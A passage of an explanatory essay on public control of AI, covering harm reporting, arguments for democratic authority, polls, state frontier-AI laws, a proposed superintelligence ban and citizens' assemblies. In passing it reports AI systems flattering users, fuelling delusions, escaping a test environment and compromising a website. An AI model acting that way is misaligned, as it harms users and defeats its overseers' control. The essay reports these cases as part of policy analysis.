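That month, the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how their chatbots affect children. It asked how they make money from engagement and whether their products foster emotional dependence, according to Jacobs's *FTC investigates OpenAI, Meta, Google over potential chatbot harm*. These questions fit the companion app well, but the inquiry only collects information. In October 2026, the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS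 News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. That investigation followed incidents in which AI models hacked into websites, so it may not cover manipulation.

### Letting the public report harm together

Regulators and courts mostly see the worst cases. A companion app that makes a million people sleep a little less may never lead to a case worth bringing, and each user may think the problem is their own. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find such widespread harms. Anyone affected by an AI system could report a bad experience, an organisation would combine the reports over time, and certain patterns would lead to action. The organisation could be the AI company, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a government agency.

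The United States already monitors vaccines this way. One report of a heart problem after a vaccination proves little, but regulators investigate when reports for one vaccine become unusually frequent. Researchers who analysed such reports found that the COVID-19 vaccines raised the risk of heart inflammation mainly in younger men, a pattern that individual doctors had not been able to see.

A public database of complaints is not enough by itself. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to the bank, which must respond. But Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted from analysing the complaints as a group. They also suggest that OpenAI quickly withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users because complaints spread on X, where anyone could see how common they were. Reports of chatbot-fuelled delusions, which appeared as long personal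 stories on Reddit, did not prompt as decisive a response, although that problem was also harder to fix.

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports a month about companion apps, and the app with the lonely character has 5% of all users. If its users complained at the average rate, about 50 of the reports would be about that app, and chance would rarely push the number above 70. If 90 arrive, the agency has good reason to ask the company for its tests of goodbye messages, but not enough evidence for a fine, because a campaign by a few dozen angry users could raise the count that much.

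Manipulation is also harder to catch this way than a vaccine's side effects. People trusted a flattering chatbot more than a neutral one, so the users most attached to a companion may be the least likely to complain about it. The system should therefore accept reports from relatives and friends, an option Dai and colleagues include. They also warn that companies may ignore the findings and that independent projects often run out of money.

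If a company can ignore reports from the public, they are only public input. A law could turn them into public authority by requiring an investigation once reports pass a set level, much like the automatic triggers at L4 of the Democracy Levels. The EU could add such a trigger to its existing complaints system, which lets anyone complain to a regulator about a breach of the AI Act. But an investigation would start only after a product had reached the public, and for the companion app it would depend on someone recognising the goodnight message as a problem.

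## Why should the public have authority over a private technology?

A law that sets what an AI company's chatbot may say overrides the people who built and paid for it. Most businesses make such decisions themselves. The public doesn't vote on a restaurant's menu, for example, and diners who dislike it can eat elsewhere. People who want public authority over AI therefore have to explain why AI companies should have less freedom than restaurants, and they usually make one of four arguments.

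### People should share in power over their lives

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, take their argument from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A group dominates other people if it can set the conditions in which they act and they have no such power over it.
2. Companies and government agencies have this one-sided power over the people whom some of their AI systems affect.
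3. Domination is unjust, and the way to end it is to give people a share of control.

The people these systems affect should share control over them. For instance, staff at X can change what users read by adjusting how much replies count in the feed's formula, but users have no such power over X.

This argument would still apply if a company always decided wisely, because its users would still depend on its goodwill. Arguments based on better results are more fragile, since they fail if experts get better results alone. Wielinga and Buijsman also cite an experiment in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of each group. Explaining the algorithm did not make people think it fairer, but letting them discuss and change the result did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. The philosophers concede that participants may simply have found that the algorithm's division was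 already the best.

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) argues that demands like this one misunderstand what democracy is for. A state needs democratic justification because it coerces people, affects their whole lives and organises their cooperation. An AI system does none of this on its own. It is used within institutions such as police forces, banks and tax offices, which laws already govern. Himmelreich would therefore leave detailed choices, such as what data to train on, to developers. Broad participation also takes a lot of time and money, which the people AI harms most are least likely to have.

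Part of this is out of date. Himmelreich published the paper ten months before ChatGPT came out, and about a quarter of Americans now say they use chatbots daily, as the blogger Andy Masley notes in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* Wielinga and Buijsman add that social media and search engines reach so far into people's lives only because of their algorithms. Detailed choices are also hard to separate from political ones. How much weight X's algorithm gives a reply is a detail, but it can determine which posts millions of people see.

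Wielinga and Buijsman are less convincing when they argue that existing laws leave too much undecided. They point out that a law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text does not mean voters have agreed to let companies replace translators with AI. But no law covers every choice a business makes, and a company that buys a faster printing press may also put people out of work. Their argument needs a threshold for how much power is too much.

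The claim about one-sided power is strongest for people who cannot avoid a system, such as job applicants, benefit claimants and anyone a dangerous model might injure. It is much weaker for an adult who can choose between several chatbots. Himmelreich's worry about the burden of participation is also reasonable, and Wielinga and Buijsman partly accept it. They would pay participants and involve them in governance more than in design. The burden is a reason not to ask citizens about everything, but the public can still exercise authority through ordinary institutions. Himmelreich wants the agencies that carry out collective decisions to become more democratic, and concludes that the question is "not so much whether AI should be democratized but how".

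### Does training on everyone's work give everyone a claim?

Senator Bernie Sanders argues that AI was "built on our collective intelligence", meaning the books, songs, code and conversations of many generations. One Project holds that the public created most of the value that makes AI possible, so the returns "are rightfully ours". *Position: The Right to AI* (2025) warns of "data enclosure", in which companies sell public knowledge and return nothing to the communities that produced it. The term recalls landowners fencing off common land.

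These arguments assume that a model's value comes largely from work the public did, and that people who supply much of a thing's value deserve a share in it. For Sanders and One Project, that share includes votes, and Sanders wants a public fund to hold half the stock of the largest AI companies.

*No One Can Control the Future*, an essay in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, answers that "influence does not create ownership". A novelist who learned to write by reading Dickens, for example, owes Dickens's descendants nothing. Every inventor builds on earlier inventions, so by Sanders's reasoning the public would own part of every business.

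Supporters can reply that a novelist doesn't copy millions of books into a machine and then sell text that competes with their authors. This is a fair point, but it mostly supports a claim by those authors, not by the public. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement gave money to particular copyright holders and none to the general public. The judge had already ruled that training on books the company had bought was lawful.

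One Project also compares public knowledge to the airwaves, which broadcasters could once use only if they served the public interest. But somebody has to decide who may broadcast because two radio stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, whereas any number of companies can train on the same encyclopaedia without using it up.

Deciding who counts as the public is also a problem. People in India, Nigeria and Britain wrote some of the text that American companies train on, but a fund owned by American citizens would leave them out.

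Models clearly depend on other people's work, which supports paying the authors and perhaps taxing the companies, but it does little to support public control. A steelmaker can demand payment from a car company, but it doesn't get a vote on which cars the company builds.

### Can competing companies restrain themselves?

One Project thinks AI executives are in a trap, because each expects a competitor to move fast if they don't. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to spend six more months testing a new model. The table shows one company's profit, in billions of dollars, and the other company faces the same choice.

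| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 10 | 3 |
| Company rushes | 12 | 6 |

Suppose two AI companies each choose between testing a model before release and rushing it out. If its rival tests, a company earns $12 billion by rushing and $10 billion by testing. If its rival rushes, it earns $6 billion by rushing and $3 billion by testing. Both therefore rush and earn $6 billion, although each would have earned $10 billion if both had tested. A fine of more than $3 billion for skipping the tests would make testing more profitable whatever the rival does, so both companies would test and be better off. One Project concludes that only a single set of binding rules can solve this problem.

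Reason's essay takes the opposite view, that customers and competitors can discipline a company without government help. In the 2010s, many politicians thought Facebook was so dominant that the government had to step in. But the share of American teenagers who used it fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022. The essay argues that if Washington had turned Facebook into a regulated utility, it might have made that dominance permanent.

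This is a good warning against writing laws around today's leading companies. But many of those teenagers were using Instagram, which has the same owner and grew from 52% to 62% of teenagers over the same years. TikTok, a real competitor, had overtaken both by 2022. Customers can also punish only the harms they notice and care about. If a company skips its safety tests and a criminal uses its model to attack a hospital, the patients can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere, because they were never its customers.

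AI companies can show some restraint. OpenAI paused its training after a security breach, and Anthropic announced a change of pace. But probably no company will hold back for long while its rivals keep going. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that even leaders of frontier AI companies are asking for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Their motives may be mixed, because a rule that a large company can easily afford may ruin a smaller competitor.

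The trap is a reason to have a common rule, but it doesn't show that the public should write it. The companies could agree on one themselves, if competition law let them. But they would choose a rule that suited them, and even a company with no rivals might skip tests if an accident would mostly hurt other people. The case for public authority therefore depends on how AI affects people outside the companies, as the argument about domination does. One Project would put an international body in charge, which leaves open what to do about countries that refuse to join.

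### Who should decide questions of value?

Many decisions about AI look technical but depend on what people care about. Engineers can estimate the chance that a new model will help somebody build a weapon, and doctors can estimate how many lives it might save through new medicines. Neither can calculate how much danger is worth accepting to get those medicines. Publix, a journalism centre in Berlin, writes that "technical expertise is not the only expertise needed" and warns that companies often present their choices as purely technical.

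The argument for citizen control adds two premises: knowing more about computers doesn't make a person's values count for more, and people in a democracy have an equal say on issues of public concern. According to an essay on democratising AI from New Global Politics, that equal say is the core of democracy, and wider access to AI is a poor substitute for it.

An obvious objection to public control is that voters know little about AI. Two people might both accept a 1% chance of disaster in return for a cure for cancer. If one of them wrongly believes the chance is 20%, they will vote differently despite having the same values. Giving people an equal say on questions of value doesn't help much if they have the facts wrong.

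One Project says citizens would set goals and limits after hearing from experts, and specialists would work out how to meet them. Voters currently have little reason to study AI because one vote in millions almost never changes a result, whereas a member of a small panel has a much better reason to pay attention. Evidence on whether members learn enough will have to come from the record of such panels in Ireland and elsewhere. Still, public ignorance is not a reason to leave these decisions to executives, who know far more but also profit from the outcome.

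Masley's more troubling objection would apply even if voters were well informed. He imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where residents vote on everything that anyone builds and the Muslims would probably never get a mosque. He then asks whether a product should be allowed to exist if a quarter of people like it, half hate it and the rest don't mind. He thinks a democracy should protect the quarter who like it, and he sees some opponents of data centres treating AI users as if their wishes didn't count. He also opposes putting the opinions of chatbots to a vote, because the majority can be wrong. For example, more Americans view Jefferson Davis, the president of the slave-holding Confederacy, positively than negatively.

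But Masley, too, thinks people have a right to demand intervention when AI concentrates power or makes very dangerous weapons easy to get, just as they should control whether their neighbours can own nuclear weapons. These cases differ from ordinary uses of AI because people can't each choose for themselves. One adult can use a chatbot to write poems while another avoids it, but nobody can opt out of the danger when a company releases a model that helps people make weapons. Somebody has to decide for everyone, and it is hard to see why that should be the company.

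### Would the people or officials be in charge?

All four arguments are for giving the public power, but in practice officials would use much of it. Adam Thierer objects to this in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He argues that if the government owned part of the AI companies, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical ideas to develop. Thierer sees markets as a process of discovery in which rival firms try many ideas and find out which ones work, and that process would end if an official picked the wrong idea for everybody.

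One Project agrees that whoever won the last election shouldn't control AI, and wants independent bodies to hold the public's shares. It argues that licences are too weak without ownership, because lobbyists gradually removed the duties that American broadcasters owed to the public. But this history supports Thierer's worry at least as well, since lobbyists who can weaken a licence can also lobby the people who hold the shares. One Project answers that citizens chosen by lottery have no donors to please, although somebody would still have to choose the experts who brief them and pay the staff.

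Thierer's objection is strongest against powers that officials can use on one company at a time, as the US government did when it imposed unexplained export controls on an AI company in 2026. It is much weaker against a law that applies to every company, because he prefers broad taxes and "generally applicable regulations" to government ownership. He therefore accepts some public authority over AI, and he and One Project mainly disagree about whether the public should also direct companies from the inside.

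### What Americans say they want

Advocates often cite polls to show that the public is on their side, though polls can't settle whether these arguments are right. In October 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked Americans about the speed of AI's development. According to the Los Angeles Times, 64% called it "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported similar figures in February, with 63% choosing "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% not sure. Neither poll came from a group that campaigns on AI, so there is little reason to doubt that most Americans are uneasy about the pace.

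It is harder to say what the public wants done. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But most also rated economic growth highly, and about half rated innovation highly. Respondents could call every goal important because they didn't have to choose between them. In December 2025, Fox News pollsters did ask voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in 10 chose the careful approach, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

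Other polls have asked about specific rules. In a Johns Hopkins University poll of 2,122 adults, published in June 2026, more than 73% wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices. Support crossed party lines and included the people who viewed AI most positively, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). A legislature could enact this right quite easily, but it would govern how other organisations use AI and hardly affect what AI companies build.

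A poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for regulation, comes closer to that. It found that 68% supported a government "formal review process" for the most advanced models before their wide release, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* The sponsor's aims are a reason for caution, but University of Maryland researchers got a higher figure after showing people arguments for and against regulation, including that private companies can respond to risks faster than the government. In their survey, 79% favoured a government test for AI programs that make decisions, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. This is probably the best evidence that people still support regulation after hearing arguments against it.

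The evidence for citizen panels is much thinner. One Project reports that 66% of Americans support "citizen panels helping set AI rules", based on polling by Blue Rose Research, a firm that works mostly for Democrats. One Project campaigns for such panels and doesn't give the question, the date or the number of people who answered. A panel whose advice a company can ignore would still be "helping", so some of the 66% might want public input but not public authority.

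### Why a poll is not a mandate

Voters who want regulation disagree about who should do it. In the December Fox poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about 1 in 10 wanted no regulation. The poll had 1,001 respondents, so the gaps between the top three are too small to mean much.

Many people also distrust the institutions that would regulate AI. The AP-NORC poll found that about 4 in 10 Americans trust neither party on AI. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 6 in 10 voters said AI use was moving too fast, but 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate it properly. Some of them might therefore prefer citizen panels, and others might want no regulation at all.

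Frazier (2026) observes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls offer "only broad indicators" of how people would judge real proposals. A mandate needs more than agreement. Voters give one by choosing a person or a text under rules that both sides accept in advance, and they can take it back at a later vote. In a poll, the pollster picks the question, about a thousand people answer it in a few seconds, and none of them has to live under a law that results. The local votes on data centres came much closer to a mandate, because voters had the rule in front of them, heard from both campaigns and knew that the result would bind their own town.

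Polls can still put pressure on elected politicians. In a poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 74% of adults said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. Legislators who ignore a majority like that for years are probably representing their voters badly. They can turn this support into a mandate by passing a specific rule and defending it at the next election. A regulator who imposed the same rule because of the polls, without a law behind it, would be using power that nobody had voted to give.

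## Can elected legislatures and regulators do the job?

The public can already turn its wishes into binding rules by electing legislators. Legislators don't have to make every decision themselves, because they can set a standard and create an agency to apply it. Courts can stop the agency from exceeding its powers, and voters can remove legislators who set the wrong standard. For example, Americans don't vote on individual medicines, but the officials who approve medicines apply a test that Congress wrote.

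One weakness of this system is that each voter has a single vote to cover every issue. Someone who wants strict rules on AI may vote for a candidate who opposes those rules but shares their views on taxes or abortion. That matters less once an issue becomes prominent, as AI now has. In one exit poll at the 2026 midterms, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

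### What three states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which is about $140 million of computing at the prices used earlier to estimate the cost of Grok 4. Companies that also took in more than $500 million the year before have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death. The law also protects employees who warn about serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold.

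California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. For example, it can fine a company that promises to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons and then releases one untested. But the company also decides how dangerous a result has to be before it holds a model back. If it sets that threshold high and follows its own procedure, it can release a model that most Californians would have wanted to stop.

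New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and covers almost the same companies. It gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, and that period starts when the company determines that an incident has happened, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The starting point could matter a lot, since OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had got onto the internet in July 2026, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

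Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027, adds annual independent audits of the large developers from 2028. Auditors can check whether a company did what it promised, but they can't reject the promise as too weak.

None of the three laws lets the public, or an official acting for it, refuse a new model. New York came close with the bill its legislature passed in June 2025, which would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped this ban. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed scaling the bill back after the technology industry lobbied against it (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). The final version also lowered the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with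 California*.

California's legislators made similar concessions. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and kept companies' risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. The state receives only confidential summaries of these assessments, even though companies now use their models heavily before anyone outside sees them. The law also stops local governments from regulating frontier models, so San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, can't write stricter rules for them.

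### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and halt work on other advanced AI until a new federal department has written rules for it. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September 2026 and Casar in the House a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. MeriTalk dated the introduction to 3 September, but the sponsors called the bill "forthcoming legislation" in a statement that day.

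The bill defines superintelligence as either a system that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or one capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The sponsors' first summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which might have outlawed models already on sale. Even with the change, someone would have to decide which domains count and how to measure performance in each.

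The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Officials could test for these abilities more easily than for superintelligence. But existing models can already deceive people when instructed to, so the ban's reach would depend largely on how the department interpreted deception.

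The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold the department could adjust each year. This is a tenth of California's threshold and, at the same rough prices, about $14 million of computing, so the pause would cover many companies well behind the frontier. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or release one that wasn't already public. The literal wording would stop a company from retraining a released chatbot that had begun to flatter its users, as GPT-4o did. The pause would be better if it exempted such repairs.

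The halt would end once the department was fully staffed and had made its rules, which could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but senators who wanted to weaken the agency delayed the confirmation of its first director until July 2013. A similar fight over a secretary of AI could prolong a pause that the sponsors describe as temporary.

After the pause, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would have to submit a plan before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. The department could inspect models and order a company to disconnect, modify or disable them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others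 could be banned from the industry for ten. Companies could be forced to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

Under this arrangement, the public would govern AI through representatives. Congress would ban anyone from building superintelligence, and officials would decide on everything short of that with advice from a board of AI experts. Ordinary citizens would have no seat on the board.

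Some people in the industry support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. But the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same risks, called for "a more measured approach". Others object that China would keep developing the technology anyway.

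The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Both versions are still in committee and will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda. But most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", could also veto the bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

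Narrower bills have a better chance of passing. Republican Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It would require incident reports and independent audits, and let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act, also bipartisan, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A 2025 U.S. Senate bill came closer to licensing. It would have barred companies from deploying an advanced system unless they submitted it to a federal evaluation programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day.

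### How licensing works for a medicine

A company that wants to sell a new heart drug in the United States first tests it in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the results and a plan for human trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object. The company gives the drug to a few dozen people to check its safety, then to a few hundred patients, and then usually to a few thousand in trials that compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. FDA reviewers examine the results, typically for about a year, and can refuse approval. If they approve the drug, the company must keep reporting side effects once it is on the market.

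A drug company has to prove that its drug is safe and effective before the FDA approves it. Under SB 53, a company can release a model unless some other law forbids it, and California has to prove a violation afterwards. The Sanders and Casar bill would move AI towards the FDA's approach. A development plan would replace the trial application, and the department's approval would replace the FDA's.

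The best-known example in favor of licensing is thalidomide, a sedative that many countries allowed in the late 1950s. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly asked its American distributor for better evidence of safety and held up approval for more than a year. Meanwhile, doctors elsewhere discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide but only about 17 in the United States, where doctors had handed out trial samples.

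Delay also harms people, but they are harder to identify. After thalidomide, Congress required companies to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs fell by more than half afterward, although other economists attribute part of the fall to a slowdown that also affected other countries. AI regulation could cause similar harm. When Ansari called for a pause, a commenter who claimed to have terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI research might save his life, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

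A general-purpose model is also harder to license than a drug. Reviewers can check whether a heart drug prevents heart attacks, but a chatbot has so many uses that tests might miss a dangerous one. Companies change their models every few weeks, so a year-long review of each change would be impractical. A regulator could require a full review only when a model's training or abilities pass a set threshold.

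A pill can't hurt anyone while it sits in a laboratory, but an AI model can do harm before it is released. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Approval before release would have come too late to prevent this. The case for checking plans before training, as the bill would, is therefore stronger than the FDA comparison suggests.

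### Control by presidential request

The federal government has influenced AI companies in 2026 mostly without new laws. In June, Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary process for companies to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov. The administration has ruled out mandatory licensing, but OpenAI still delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The September accord between Trump and six AI companies is also voluntary.

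Asking a company to delay a release voluntarily can work quickly. But a company that depends on the government for contracts, export permission and power for its data centres may not feel free to refuse. It may also agree because it expects a favour in return. No statute sets out what officials must show before they ask for a delay or when they must let the release go ahead.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, was much more hostile. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk, which could also cost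 it business with military contractors. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California blocked the measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public stance, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

An elected government has a good argument that a contractor shouldn't set military policy. If Anthropic can forbid a use of AI in war, its executives are making a decision that belongs to the public. But the department could have bought from another company, and punishing a supplier for its terms goes well beyond that. Congress could have decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance, but it hadn't, so a company and a cabinet secretary fought over the question.

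This kind of power has some democratic basis, because voters elected the president and did not elect any AI executive. But voters can't judge a decision without knowing the reasons for it, as with the unexplained export controls earlier in 2026. Trump's order on model sharing was at least published, while a private request to delay a product may not be. Officials could also use such requests to favour a friendly company or punish a critical one. Emergency powers like those in the FRONTIER Act would be more democratic than the current practice if they required published reasons, an expiry date and a quick court hearing.

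### Can regulators keep up?

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law takes effect about 18 months later. If the computing power used to train frontier models keeps growing fivefold a year, it would grow about elevenfold in that time. A legislature that wrote detailed technical rules would always be regulating old models.

Legislators can reduce this problem by writing the goal into law and letting an agency update the details, as the Sanders and Casar bill does with its computing threshold. New York's new office could update reporting rules in the same way. But voters have less control over what an agency decides, so the legislature should keep the big choices, such as whether companies may sell a model that can help build weapons.

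Governments also lack expertise, because AI companies pay far more than agencies can. But a regulator doesn't need to be better than the industry at making the product. The FDA, for example, requires drug companies to produce the evidence and concentrates on finding flaws in it. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited researchers from leading AI companies despite the pay gap. Its bigger problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly won't give it access, without which its expertise doesn't help.

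### Would the companies capture their regulator?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Companies care a lot about each rule and track it daily, while each member of the public gains only a little from it and rarely notices. Regulators may also hope for a job in the industry, or hear only from companies.

A department that grants charters for advanced AI could protect OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from new competitors, especially if only they could afford the paperwork. The US Civil Aeronautics Board protected existing airlines from competition. From 1938 it decided which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the market for major scheduled routes, and it approved none.

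The Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety, let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor pushed their noses down. Congressional investigators found that Boeing had played down the software to regulators. AI regulators would also be strongly tempted to delegate, because the companies know their models best and increasingly use AI to test them.

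Even the FDA has come under pressure. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards its reviews, and in return the agency has accepted deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of their data. New York will also charge AI developers to fund its oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Setting those fees by law would be wiser than renegotiating them with the industry every five years, as the FDA does.

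Regulation can still be useful despite these examples. Flying on a large American airline is extremely safe despite the 737 MAX, and few people would want to buy medicines that nobody had checked. Legislatures can also fix captured agencies. Congress voted in 1978 to end the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over routes and fares, and in 2020 it tightened the rules for certifying aircraft. But the first reform took 40 years and the second came only after two crashes, and a mistake with a very dangerous AI model might leave no chance for later reform.

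AI companies can also influence regulation before an agency exists. They lobbied New York's governor while she was deciding whether to sign the RAISE Act, and they spend heavily on elections. Legislators can make regulatory capture harder by requiring agencies to publish the evidence behind each approval, restricting officials' moves into industry jobs and letting outsiders challenge decisions in court.

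### Can Washington override the states?

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have such laws. But a president can't repeal a state law by order. Either a court has to strike it down or Congress has to pass a law that overrides it. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

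One democratic argument for a single national rule is that California's legislators answer only to Californians, but a company that changes its model to satisfy them changes it for everyone. Different rules in 50 states would also cost companies money without necessarily making anyone safer. These are good reasons for Congress to replace the state laws with a federal one at least as strong, but not to remove them without a replacement, since voters in all 50 states would then have less control than voters in three states have now.

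The conflict between state laws is also smaller than the industry suggests. New York rewrote its law to match many of California's definitions, and a company that reports every serious incident within New York's 72-hour deadline will usually meet California's 15-day deadline too.

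## How would a citizens' assembly set rules for AI?

A citizens' assembly gives perhaps 100 ordinary people the time and advice, which most voters lack, to reach an informed decision on a subject like AI. Organisers choose the members by lottery, a method known as sortition, which ancient Athens used to fill most of its public offices. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had counted 733 assemblies and similar panels by October 2023, according to DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*.

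Nearly all of these panels could only give advice. In *I helped build Facebook and saw it go wrong*, One Project's founder, Rosenstein (2026), compares assemblies to voluntary juries and wants them to have "real authority to set binding goals and constraints" for AI.

### Which questions suit an assembly?

Suppose an AI model breaks into a hospital's computers. Engineers have to find out what went wrong within hours, and officials have to decide just as quickly whether to shut the model down. An assembly that meets on weekends can't do either in time, and telling its members how the attack worked might help the next attacker. But an assembly could decide beforehand how much risk of such attacks is acceptable and what officials may do in an emergency. For example, it might let them switch off a model for three days without a court order, but not read users' conversations. Afterwards, an assembly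 could judge whether the company and the officials had kept to those limits. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, proposes roughly this division of work.

One Project, which would also leave the technical details to experts, suggests referendums to ratify what assemblies decide.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore wants to start by asking people much broader questions about what AI should do for them, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. AI models would collect answers from a huge number of users within months. Slower human assemblies, ending with a global one, would then correct the result. Landemore expects the final text to bind governments only as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce it, but governments that flouted it would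 damage their reputations.

Broad questions suit a declaration of principles, but a regulator can't do much with an answer like "AI should respect human dignity". An assembly that is supposed to produce a binding rule needs a narrower question, such as this one:

> When, if ever, may a company let people use an AI model that could help them break into the computers of a hospital, a power grid or a water supply?

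This question is partly about values, because the same model could help a hospital's security staff find a weakness before criminals do. It also allows any answer from "never" to "always". If the organisers had asked how to keep the benefits of such models while protecting hospitals, they would have assumed that companies should release them.

### How the lottery works

Organisers usually run two lotteries. They first contact many people at random and ask those who are interested for details such as age and education. They then draw the members from these volunteers, with quotas so that the assembly resembles the population. According to Mehr Demokratie's *France draws lots again* (2026), French organisers called about 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers to fill 150 seats in an assembly that began in September 2026. They balanced the members by gender, age, education, occupation, region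 and whether they lived in a town or the countryside.

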